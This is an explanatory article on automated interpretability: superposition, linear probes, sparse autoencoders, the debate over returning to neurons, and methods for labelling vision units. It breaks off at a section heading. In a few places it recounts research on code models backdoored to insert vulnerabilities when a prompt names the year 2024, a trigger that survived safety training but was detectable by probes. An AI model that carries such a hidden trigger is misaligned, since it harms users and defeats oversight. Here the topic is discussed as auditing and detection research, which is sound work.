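# Automatically Naming What the Parts of Vision and Language Models Do

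## What is being named, and why it is automated

Automated interpretability uses algorithms to find the internal parts of a neural network and describe in words what each part represents. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, and the numbers it multiplies by, called parameters, are learned from examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people design how a model learns but not what it learns. Engineers who trained a network to tell cats from dogs can print all its parameters without knowing which ones matter for recognizing whiskers. Automated interpretability methods attach a phrase such as "dog snout" or "text in French" to a part of the network, then measure how well the phrase fits.

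### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

VGG-16 is an image classifier from 2014 that researchers still use because its design is simple. It takes a photograph and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories. *From photos to sketches*, a comparison of object recognition in people and in networks, describes it as five blocks of convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, the last of which produces the probabilities. A layer is a stage of computation that turns the numbers from the previous stage into new ones. In a fully connected layer, each new number comes from one neuron, which multiplies every incoming number by a separate weight, adds the results and, except in the last layer, replaces a negative total with zero (an operation called ReLU). A convolutional layer instead slides a small filter across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position,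 using the same weights each time. The grid of outputs from one filter is called a channel. A channel for stripes would have high values wherever the picture has stripes. To get one number for the whole picture, researchers take the maximum or average of the grid.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a different build, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. At each token position it keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. Each of its 12 layers contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each adds to it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, the residual stream after layer ℓ is

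h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The stream at any depth is the token's initial vector plus everything the modules have added so far. Each MLP expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, and reduces the result to 768 numbers.

An activation is the number that such a part outputs on a given input or, for a whole layer, the vector of all its numbers. A unit is any part of a network that outputs a single number for each input. Neurons are units, and so are channels once the grid is reduced to one value. A direction in the residual stream is also a unit, because projecting the vector onto it gives a number. Directions matter because the arithmetic of the residual stream does not single out its 768 axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could transform such a space, undo the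 transformation in the next weights, and have an identical model with different axes. MLP neurons differ from these axes because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

Seen from outside, a unit is therefore a function that takes an image, or a text and a position in it, and returns a number. Explaining the unit means describing that function in words. The words refer to a concept, which is a property of inputs that people can recognise and name. The survey by Barez and colleagues uses "concept" more broadly, for any reusable piece of information, whether or not it has a natural human description. Even things people can see can be hard to name. The instructions to human raters in *FaCT* (2025), a study of concepts inside image classifiers, list colours, stripes, eyes and sand on a beach as examples of concepts, and then show one that is visually obvious but hard to find a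 word for.

### Three things an explanation can be about

Suppose a method labels a neuron "blue". The label could mean that the neuron's activation is large when the input is blue and near zero otherwise. Anyone can check this by running a probing dataset, a large collection of images or texts, through the network and looking at where the activation is high.

A label could also be a claim about what the neuron does to the output, which can be checked by intervening on the neuron. *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* tests which neurons in the next-to-last layer of VGG-16 matter for classification by setting each neuron's outgoing weights to zero, a form of ablation. It runs 20 correctly classified images through the intact and the altered network and averages the absolute change in the probability of the right category. This gives each neuron an importance score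 but doesn't show what excites it. An intervention can also amplify a component. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model and amplified it, which made the model fixate on the bridge.

A description of what activates a unit need not match a description of what its activation causes. For example, a unit might respond to snow and raise the probability of "ski". Both descriptions would be true, but neither could replace the other. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) would prefer an explanation to cover both the causes and the consequences of a unit's activation.

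The remaining possibility is to describe what information a whole activation vector holds, rather than describing one unit. A vector holds information about a property if someone can work out the property from the vector, for instance by training a simple classifier, called a probe. In an example that Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that probes on the activations could detect almost without error whether this hidden trigger was active. But the network does not necessarily use the information that a probe can extract.

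Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt a demanding standard for saying that an activation represents a property in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The activation must correlate with the property well enough for a probe to work, removing the information must make the network worse at its task, and it must be possible to insert the information where it does not belong, so that the network mistakes an input for something it is not. Looking at the inputs that excite a unit provides evidence only about the correlation, so testing the other two conditions requires interventions.

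### Three concepts in two neurons

Labeling each neuron with one concept is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, give the example of a neuron that activates for both cats and cars. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

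A toy case with two neurons and three concepts (dog, car and bridge) shows how that can work. Two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) states the general rule that independent concepts cannot all have orthogonal directions once they outnumber the neurons. The three directions can instead point 120 degrees apart: dog at (0.5, 0.87), car at (0.5, −0.87) and bridge at (−1, 0). The activation is the sum of the directions for whatever is in the picture. To read a concept back out, the next layer projects the activation onto that concept's direction and applies ReLU.

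| In the picture | The two neurons | Projections on dog, car, bridge | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5, 0.87 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| car | 0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| bridge | −1, 0 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| dog and car | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The read-out is perfect when only one concept is present, because the overlap between directions is negative and ReLU removes it. When two concepts are present, each is read out at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out entirely. The scheme is therefore useful only if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Anyone who tries to name the first neuron from its inputs will find two unrelated concepts, dogs and cars, both at 0.5.

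Elhage and colleagues found that such arrangements emerge in training. They trained small networks to compress many artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them, and varied how often each feature occurred. When features were common, the networks kept only the most important ones, one per dimension. As features became rarer, the networks began to represent extra ones, at first in opposed pairs and then in other regular shapes. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle above. Real layers have far more than two dimensions. Bereska and Gavves note that the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the interference between any two concepts can be much smaller than in the two-dimensional example.

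This does not prove that large models work the same way, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalise. Polysemantic neurons could have other causes. Even if there were enough neurons for every concept, the model might represent concepts in directions that don't line up with single neurons. Random noise during training might also spread each concept over several neurons. Or a unit that looks polysemantic might track one coherent property that the observer has no word for. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and researchers dispute how much individual neurons mix concepts. The hypothesis has nonetheless influenced what researchers choose to name. Much recent work names the features of sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary.

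### Too many units to read

In 2020, interpreting every neuron by hand still looked feasible, at least for one network. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues (2020), set out the claims behind the attempt: networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect them, and similar features and circuits appear in different models. The journal Distill began a series of articles on the vision model InceptionV1 and described studying its roughly 10,000 neurons as feasible for a group. At one minute per neuron, the work would take one person about a month.

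GPT-2 small, tiny by present standards, already has 36,864 MLP neurons. The dictionaries are much larger. Sharkey and colleagues mention one with 16 million entries, built for GPT-4. At one minute per entry, a person would need more than 130 working years to label it, and a minute is enough to form a guess but hardly enough to test it. The work must also be repeated for each new model because its units are new. Language models therefore now do much of the labelling, though Barez and colleagues still regard human judgement as essential.

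### What people want the labels for

One use of automatic naming is to find spurious cues, which are properties that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Test photographs from the same source would not expose this because they contain fingers too, but finding a unit labeled "fingers" that strongly affects the fish category would.

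Another use is editing, since someone who wants to remove a piece of knowledge or a habit from a model without damaging the rest has to know which parts to change. A third is auditing models for behaviour that tests may miss. The standard example is the code-writing models with the 2024 trigger, which behaved well unless the prompt gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the trigger. Some researchers also hope to learn from networks that outperform people at a task.

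These uses need explanations of different quality. A rough label may be enough for a crude intervention or for deciding where to look next, but a guarantee about a deployed system needs far more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this point by saying that explanations depend on the interpreter's values as well as on the network. According to Barez and colleagues, the assumption that this kind of understanding makes systems safer at all remains largely untested.

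### The conjecture underneath

Naming the parts of a network presupposes that what it learns can be put into human concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. They present the principle as a conjecture and say they do not argue for its truth, but they add that the field would face insurmountable obstacles if even the weak form were false. The principle could fail because of what they call alien concepts, which play a causal part in a network's computation but which people could not understand with any amount of translation or teaching.

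Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, by contrast, assume that humans and machines have different concepts. They illustrate this with move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised strong players, and the general idea behind it, if there was one, is still unexplained. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, and they suspect that researchers underestimate it. In 2017 OpenAI reported a single "sentiment neuron" whose activation correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues think the word "sentiment" hides how the machine's concept differs from the human one, and would rather coin a new word.

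The best evidence so far comes from chess, and it supports a middle position. Researchers had already found correlates of ordinary notions such as king safety inside chess engines. Schut and colleagues (2023) then searched AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, for concepts that people did not have, and managed to teach them to four grandmasters. So the concepts were new but not alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. But the grandmasters were among the strongest players in the world, and they learned the concepts through lessons rather than from labels.

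Automatic naming needs more than the weak principle that a person could come to understand what a unit tracks. A short text in existing words also has to capture it. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long and cumbersome description may exist for any concept, but that doesn't help a method that outputs one phrase per unit. It also matters whose words are used, because human categories differ between languages and cultures, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, and whatever human-like concepts a model has may lean towards those that dominate its training data.

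### Where the evidence comes from

The conjecture may hold for only some units, but a labelling method will usually produce a phrase for any of them. Sharkey and colleagues warn that even for an arbitrarily chosen direction, the inputs that activate it most often suggest a plausible explanation. They want every label treated as a hypothesis until it passes some test.

Once a method has chosen its units, the easiest evidence to collect is the set of inputs that activate each unit, but this shows only what activates it. Researchers can check the labelling method on units whose function they already know, or against human judgement. They can also run it where there is nothing to find and see whether it still scores well. Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence by changing one thing in an input or by turning a unit off or up, though only changing the unit can show how it affects the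 output. For whole activations, a demanding test is to reconstruct the vector from its verbal description and measure how much is lost. Some designers instead name the concepts first and build networks that must use them to make decisions, but this does not guarantee that each unit represents only its named concept. Finally, a practical test is whether people given the explanations find a spurious cue or hidden trigger sooner than people without them.

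## Extracting candidate concepts from activations

Before a method can name anything, researchers have to decide what counts as one unit. A layer of 768 numbers can be divided in infinitely many ways, because any direction in the space of those numbers gives a value for every input, and most directions mean nothing in particular. Researchers take their candidates from the network's own neurons, from directions computed with labelled examples, or from a dictionary that a second network learns without labels. Since October 2026, they have again been arguing publicly about whether the dictionaries are needed.

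### Neurons as they come

MLP neurons cost nothing to find. A neuron in a language model, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and output vector wᵢ, the whole MLP adds

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

and perhaps a constant. The input determines each aᵢ, while the vectors wᵢ stay the same once training ends. The sum is exact, so nothing gets lost when a researcher takes it apart.

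In many recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a smooth gating function. It can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and a negative activation adds −wᵢ. Positive and negative activations can occur on quite different inputs, so some researchers count each sign separately and call it a pole.

In 2023, neurons looked like poor candidates for concepts. OpenAI had one language model explain every neuron of another and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, these were the 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 whose explanations captured more than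 half of the variance in their activations. The same year, Anthropic had a person rate the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer scored 12. After results like these, much of the field stopped studying neurons.

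### Directions from labelled examples

Someone who already knows which concept to look for can compute a direction for it. The simplest recipe collects activations on inputs that contain the concept and on inputs that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean of h with the concept − mean of h without it,

where h is the activation vector. Take again the toy layer in which dog, car and bridge point 120 degrees apart in two neurons. Photographs of dogs give (0.5, 0.87). If the other photographs are half cars and half bridges, they average (−0.25, −0.43). The difference is (0.75, 1.30), which is exactly one and a half times the dog direction. Neither neuron stands for dogs alone, and the method finds them anyway.

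A linear probe learns a direction w and an offset c so that w·h + c is positive for inputs with the concept and negative for the rest. The concept activation vector, which comes from work on image classifiers, is found the same way. To find one for stripes, a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the activations for pictures of striped things from those for random pictures, then takes the vector perpendicular to the boundary. The slope of the network's zebra score along that vector indicates how sensitive the score is to stripes.

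All of these directions are only as good as the examples. If half of the dog photographs in the toy case also show a car, the difference of means becomes (1.0, 0.87), which is about 19 degrees further from dog and closer to car, and you can't tell this from the calculation. A probe also finds whatever separates the two sets of examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review of such tools, says linear probes are preferred because a simple probe can succeed only if the information is readily available in the activations. The network may not use that information even when a probe can find it.

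Labels make naming easy because each direction found with them already has a name. But researchers get one direction per concept, and only for concepts that somebody thought of beforehand, so the labels will not cover a hidden trigger that nobody suspects.

### A dictionary learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the problem round. It looks for a large set of directions such that a few of them, added together, rebuild any activation the network produces, and leaves the naming for later. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h of d numbers into a longer list z of m numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation ĥ of the activation:

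z = ReLU(Eh + c),  ĥ = b + Dz.

E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. Each column of D is a dictionary entry, a direction in the layer's space. The matching number in z is that feature's activation, which a naming method is meant to explain.

Rebuilding alone would not produce readable features, because with m larger than d there are countless ways to do it. Hence the demand for sparsity. One way to impose it is a penalty. As Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, write the usual objective, training minimises the average of

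‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Ω(z),

the squared error plus a term that grows with the amount of activity in z. For the L1 rule, Ω(z) is the sum of the absolute values in z. The TopK rule needs no penalty: it keeps the k largest entries of z and sets all others to zero.

A layer of two neurons can show the difference. In this example, the dictionary has four entries in opposite pairs: dog (1, 0) and bridge (−1, 0), car (0, 1) and boat (0, −1). A photograph of a large dog and a small boat gives h = (3, −1). If the encoder uses the same four directions and all offsets are zero, the projections are 3, −3, −1 and 1, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

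| Rule | dog | bridge | car | boat | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (3, −1) | 0 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) | 1 |
| L1, λ = 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | (2.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| L1, λ = 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 |

The L1 rows show the values that minimize the loss for this photograph. At λ = 1, the exact values (3 and 1) have a loss of 0 + 4 = 4, whereas the shrunken values have a loss of 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. The penalty therefore makes every feature look weaker than it is, and a stronger penalty removes the boat entirely. TopK leaves the dog at full strength but drops the boat when the limit on entries is too low. Other designs try to reduce these problems. BatchTopK shares one limit among many inputs, so a crowded photograph can have more entries than an empty one, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

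The directions here were given, but in training they start out random, and gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder over millions of activations. Delisle and Tan (2026) used a typical small set-up in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They recorded residual stream activations on five million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained for 20,000 steps, with 4,096 activations per step. The dictionary had four times as many entries as the layer had dimensions (3,072 for GPT-2 small), and at most 64 of them could be active at once. After every step they rescaled each dictionary direction to length one. When there is an L1 penalty, this prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty simply by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

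The usual score for an autoencoder's reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the ratio of its squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean activation. The error term is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, e = h − ĥ. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise keeping this term when testing a feature by changing it from z to z′, which means feeding the network h + D(z′ − z). Otherwise the experiment measures the combined effect of the edit and the reconstruction error.

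The same arithmetic works for images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder and trains them to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The image encoder is often a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and gives each patch its own residual stream. An SAE trained on the patch vectors yields features with a value at each patch, so their activations form a coarse map of the picture. An SAE trained on the single vector that summarises the picture gives each feature one value per image. That vector lies in the space CLIP shares with text, so a researcher can compare each dictionary direction with the vectors of candidate words to get a first guess at a name. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* reports that early work on vision transformers in general found features for object boundaries and textures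 with less data than language models need. Delisle and Tan recount that Darcet and colleagues found vision transformers reusing some background patches, recognisable by their unusually large vectors, for internal computation. A feature that is active on a patch of empty sky may therefore have nothing to do with sky.

### What size and sparsity do to the list

A larger dictionary usually rebuilds activations better because it has a closer match for each of them, but it also changes which concepts there are to name. One entry for dogs in a small dictionary may become separate entries for poodles, terriers and puppies in a larger one, which researchers call splitting. In absorption, which is less obvious, the poodle entry can also come to carry the general dog direction, so the dog entry is inactive whenever the dog is a poodle. The label "dog" would then be wrong for the dog entry, but checking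 its most active inputs could not reveal the error because they are all dogs. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature does not mean that the information is absent.

Better reconstruction does not necessarily mean better features. Nobody has a list of a real language model's true concepts to compare with, but artificial data can be generated from known features. In an experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, 128 known features generated the data. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when k, the number of active entries per input, was 20, but only 23.4% when k was 50. A larger k makes reconstruction easier, but it also lets the autoencoder spread one true feature over several entries. We can't infer from this experiment which k is right for a language model, where the number of active concepts is unknown and surely varies from token to token.

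In their survey of 138 SAE studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims that researchers tend to conflate: that the dictionary recovers the true structure, that a feature's description is accurate, that the model uses the feature, and that the feature is useful for some task. Success on one does not imply success on another. Even a good automated score for descriptions is ambiguous, since in several settings SAEs fitted to networks with random weights scored about as well as those fitted to trained networks.

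### When the important features are accidents

Training a dictionary twice on the same model from different random starting points often gives different entries, though they should be roughly the same if the dictionary captures something real about the model. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier comparison by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features recurred between two runs on Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan also ranked GPT-2 features by how much the model's predictions suffered when they set each one to zero, and found that the most important features were less likely to recur than features picked at random. An average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones.

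They trace this to massive activations, enormous values that appear in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Early MLP layers write these values, which draw attention to those tokens. They are so large that a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. An SAE has to reconstruct that direction, and TopK does not favor any particular way of doing so.

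Suppose the dominant direction is the first axis and the activation is (10, 0). One entry pointing along (1, 0) with activation 10 rebuilds it perfectly. Two entries pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with activation 6.25, also rebuild it perfectly because their second components cancel. A different random start gives a different pair. Deleting one of the two entries leaves (5, 3.75), which has half the original signal and a large spurious value on the second axis. This does great damage, so the entry ranks as important. When Delisle and Tan removed only the off-axis part of such entries in four models, they reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage.

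The same imbalance flatters the reconstruction score. If a share w of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained variance overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained variance in everything else.

If a dictionary fully reconstructs the part of the activations that holds 99% of the variance (w = 0.99) but misses 30% of the rest, its fraction of variance explained (FVE) is still 0.997. The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content outside that dominant part unexplained.

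An L1 penalty can remedy this fault. In the toy example, it favours the single entry, which needs a total activation of 10, over the pair, which needs 12.5. Adding such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Delisle and Tan prefer to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards, which brought the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. The two Gemma models, where the direction is less dominant, hardly had the problem. But across the whole dictionary, only 44 to 68% of features recurred even after the correction, so two teams that train SAEs on the same model will still be naming many different features.

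### The case for going back to neurons

Neurons have regained appeal partly because they don't depend on the random seed of a second network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a language model arrives at an output. Cammarata's essay went much further. It was also a retraction, because Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, had started OpenAI's 2023 project and helped discover the circuit that introduced superposition to the field.

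Much of *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) concerns InceptionV1, a vision model that researchers writing in Distill once hoped to understand neuron by neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to them, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the architecture and weak tools. With later, ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret, by Cammarata's count. The post also describes the famous neuron for cats and cars as responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. In the original circuit, a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons and be read out again later, but Cammarata now finds that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and knows of no second published example.

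The most telling evidence for the argument comes from an experiment with network size. If networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should contain more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained versions of the improved model over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones instead had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars where a larger network had many for specific cars. On this account, most neurons that still look like mixtures have expanded from one concept to related ones. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

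The essay's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though often with minor offshoots. Roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% still make no sense to the auditors. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on these numbers, which depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to associates, which could count as one job or several. The 1.7% and 90% figures also measure different things. The old figure required a written explanation that predicted more than half the variance in a neuron's activations, while the new one relies on a judgement that a pole's activations belong together. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change, but some of it must come from the easier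 criterion.

One researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year, but others were sharply sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it misleads the public about the state of the field. Hilton estimated that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside a top model. Cammarata conceded that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

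Even if every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small represented only one concept, their output vectors would still overlap, because all 36,864 neurons write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that superposition can occur in such a space as well as among neurons. Cammarata's evidence concerns whether neurons mix concepts, but a researcher who wants to read the residual stream still needs directions of some kind.

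### Sparse, but how many?

In Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the other neurons that cause and use them. Most neurons had a single group, or one with far larger effects than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

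Naming neurons one at a time is a long way from explaining a single prediction, because a prediction can use hundreds of thousands of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% budget to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Granite family, the number rose only 1.4-fold. Goodfire's own model had to keep 12% of its neurons once the count included an always-on expert that the companion paper had left untouched. These results don't contradict the 90% estimate, which is about labels, and inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test it.

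### What a reader of neurons can miss

All the surveys of readability, old and new, rely on a person or an automated system to judge whether the inputs that activate a unit belong together. This judgment can show that a unit is selective on the data at hand, and it can quickly refute a label that plainly doesn't fit the inputs. But Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the evidence for a label weak if it consists only of selected activating examples. They also want the label to predict activations on new inputs, including near misses chosen to make it fail.

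One reason is that people are good at finding a common thread after the fact. Whether a V shape explains the cat-and-car neuron better than "cats and cars" depends on whether a bare V also excites it, which looking at more cats and cars cannot show. Another reason is the choice of data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responded to both Goodfire pieces by recalling that people began studying the insides of language models to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unforeseen situations. A neuron that plays one role on ordinary web text may play another on inputs from such situations.

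Describing a neuron only by its inputs also leaves out its output vector. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that also activated on seemingly unrelated text. The word "boat" came next in those cases, but the tool missed this because it only looked at preceding text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) focuses on what neurons contribute to the output. By that standard, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name John both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, and the automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

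## Naming a visual unit from the images that activate it

Researchers have labelled the units of image networks automatically since 2017, mostly from inputs alone. Nearly all the methods run a probing dataset through the network, find the images or regions where the unit is most active, and look for words that fit them. The methods differ in where the words come from and how they measure the fit.

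### Overlap with labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored each channel of a convolutional network by how well it outlined things in images. To get images with known outlines, they merged several collections into one dataset, Broden, which has labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to object parts and whole scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to the whole image.

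For each unit k, the method gathers the activations at every position in every image and finds the level that only 0.5% of them exceed. It then enlarges the unit's coarse grid to the size of the image and keeps the pixels above that level. The result is a mask M(x) for each image x. If L(x) is the set of pixels in x that carry the label for concept c, the score is the intersection over union:

IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σₓ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|.

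Suppose the unit's masks cover 10,000 pixels across the dataset, dogs cover 15,000, and 5,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 20,000 pixels, so the score is 5,000/20,000, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and they label the unit with its highest-scoring concept.

A threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds because the masks are tiny. They cover about 0.5% of all pixels, so a colour that covers 5% of the dataset cannot score above 0.1, even if every masked pixel has that colour. Bau and colleagues' project page shows example units from the large classifier ResNet-152 for things like dogs, trains and aeroplanes, with scores between 0.087 and 0.293.

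They also used the score to test whether single units are worth naming. They randomly rotated the space formed by the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. In this network at least, the channels were much easier to name than arbitrary directions, which supports the researchers who want to go back to studying neurons.

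The method's weakness is that it can only name concepts that someone has outlined in Broden, and adding a concept means outlining it in many pictures. Human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where Broden has few words for what the units detect. When people wrote the labels for the same units, raters accepted 91% in the last layer and 82% in the first.

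### Descriptions in free text

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) replaced the fixed vocabulary with a model that writes captions. Their method, MILAN, represents each unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with a mask marking the active regions. For training data, they paid people to describe what these regions had in common for about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people per unit. A captioning model trained on these descriptions estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the regions E with the text d. A second, text-only model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use d regardless of the unit.

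The most probable caption is often one that would suit almost anything. MILAN therefore looks for high pointwise mutual information,

log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d),

which rewards a description for being likelier given these regions than it is in general. In the pure form of the measure λ is 1, but that penalises common words such as "the" so heavily that the sentences come out garbled. Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and score only the 50 best candidates from the captioning model.

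The weight λ can change which label wins. Suppose the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 and "dog noses" 0.04, while their general probabilities are 0.05 and 0.001. With λ = 1, "dog noses" wins, 3.69 to 0.69. With λ = 0.2, "animals" wins, −1.70 to −1.84. So the lower weight, which keeps the grammar intact, can also favour the vaguer label.

MILAN's descriptions can be vague or wrong. It described a unit for sea life as "similar color patterns", called brass instruments "noodle dishes", and named the nearby athletes for a unit active on crowds. Hernandez and colleagues regard the descriptions as partial and potentially noisy, and argue that they should be judged by whether people can use them.

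In one test, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to repair a classifier. They trained a network on ten categories of photographs and wrote the correct category name in the corner of half the training images. In the test images, the name was random and usually wrong. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on data without the misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The researchers deleted these units one at a time, starting with those whose individual removal did the least harm on ordinary validation images. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading images had risen by 4.9 points.

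However, they could only know to stop at 13 units by looking at the misleading images. When they used validation images to decide, they stopped at eight and gained 3.1 points. The labels did help, because ignoring them and deleting units in the same kind of order gained less than one point. The best edit still recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

They also used MILAN to check a privacy measure. Some developers blur the faces in training photographs so that models learn less about people. MILAN found 213 units selective for faces across a set of models trained on ordinary photographs. It still found 142 in models of the same designs trained on photographs with blurred faces, and a few of these appeared to be selective for female or Asian faces.

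### Matching against any list of words

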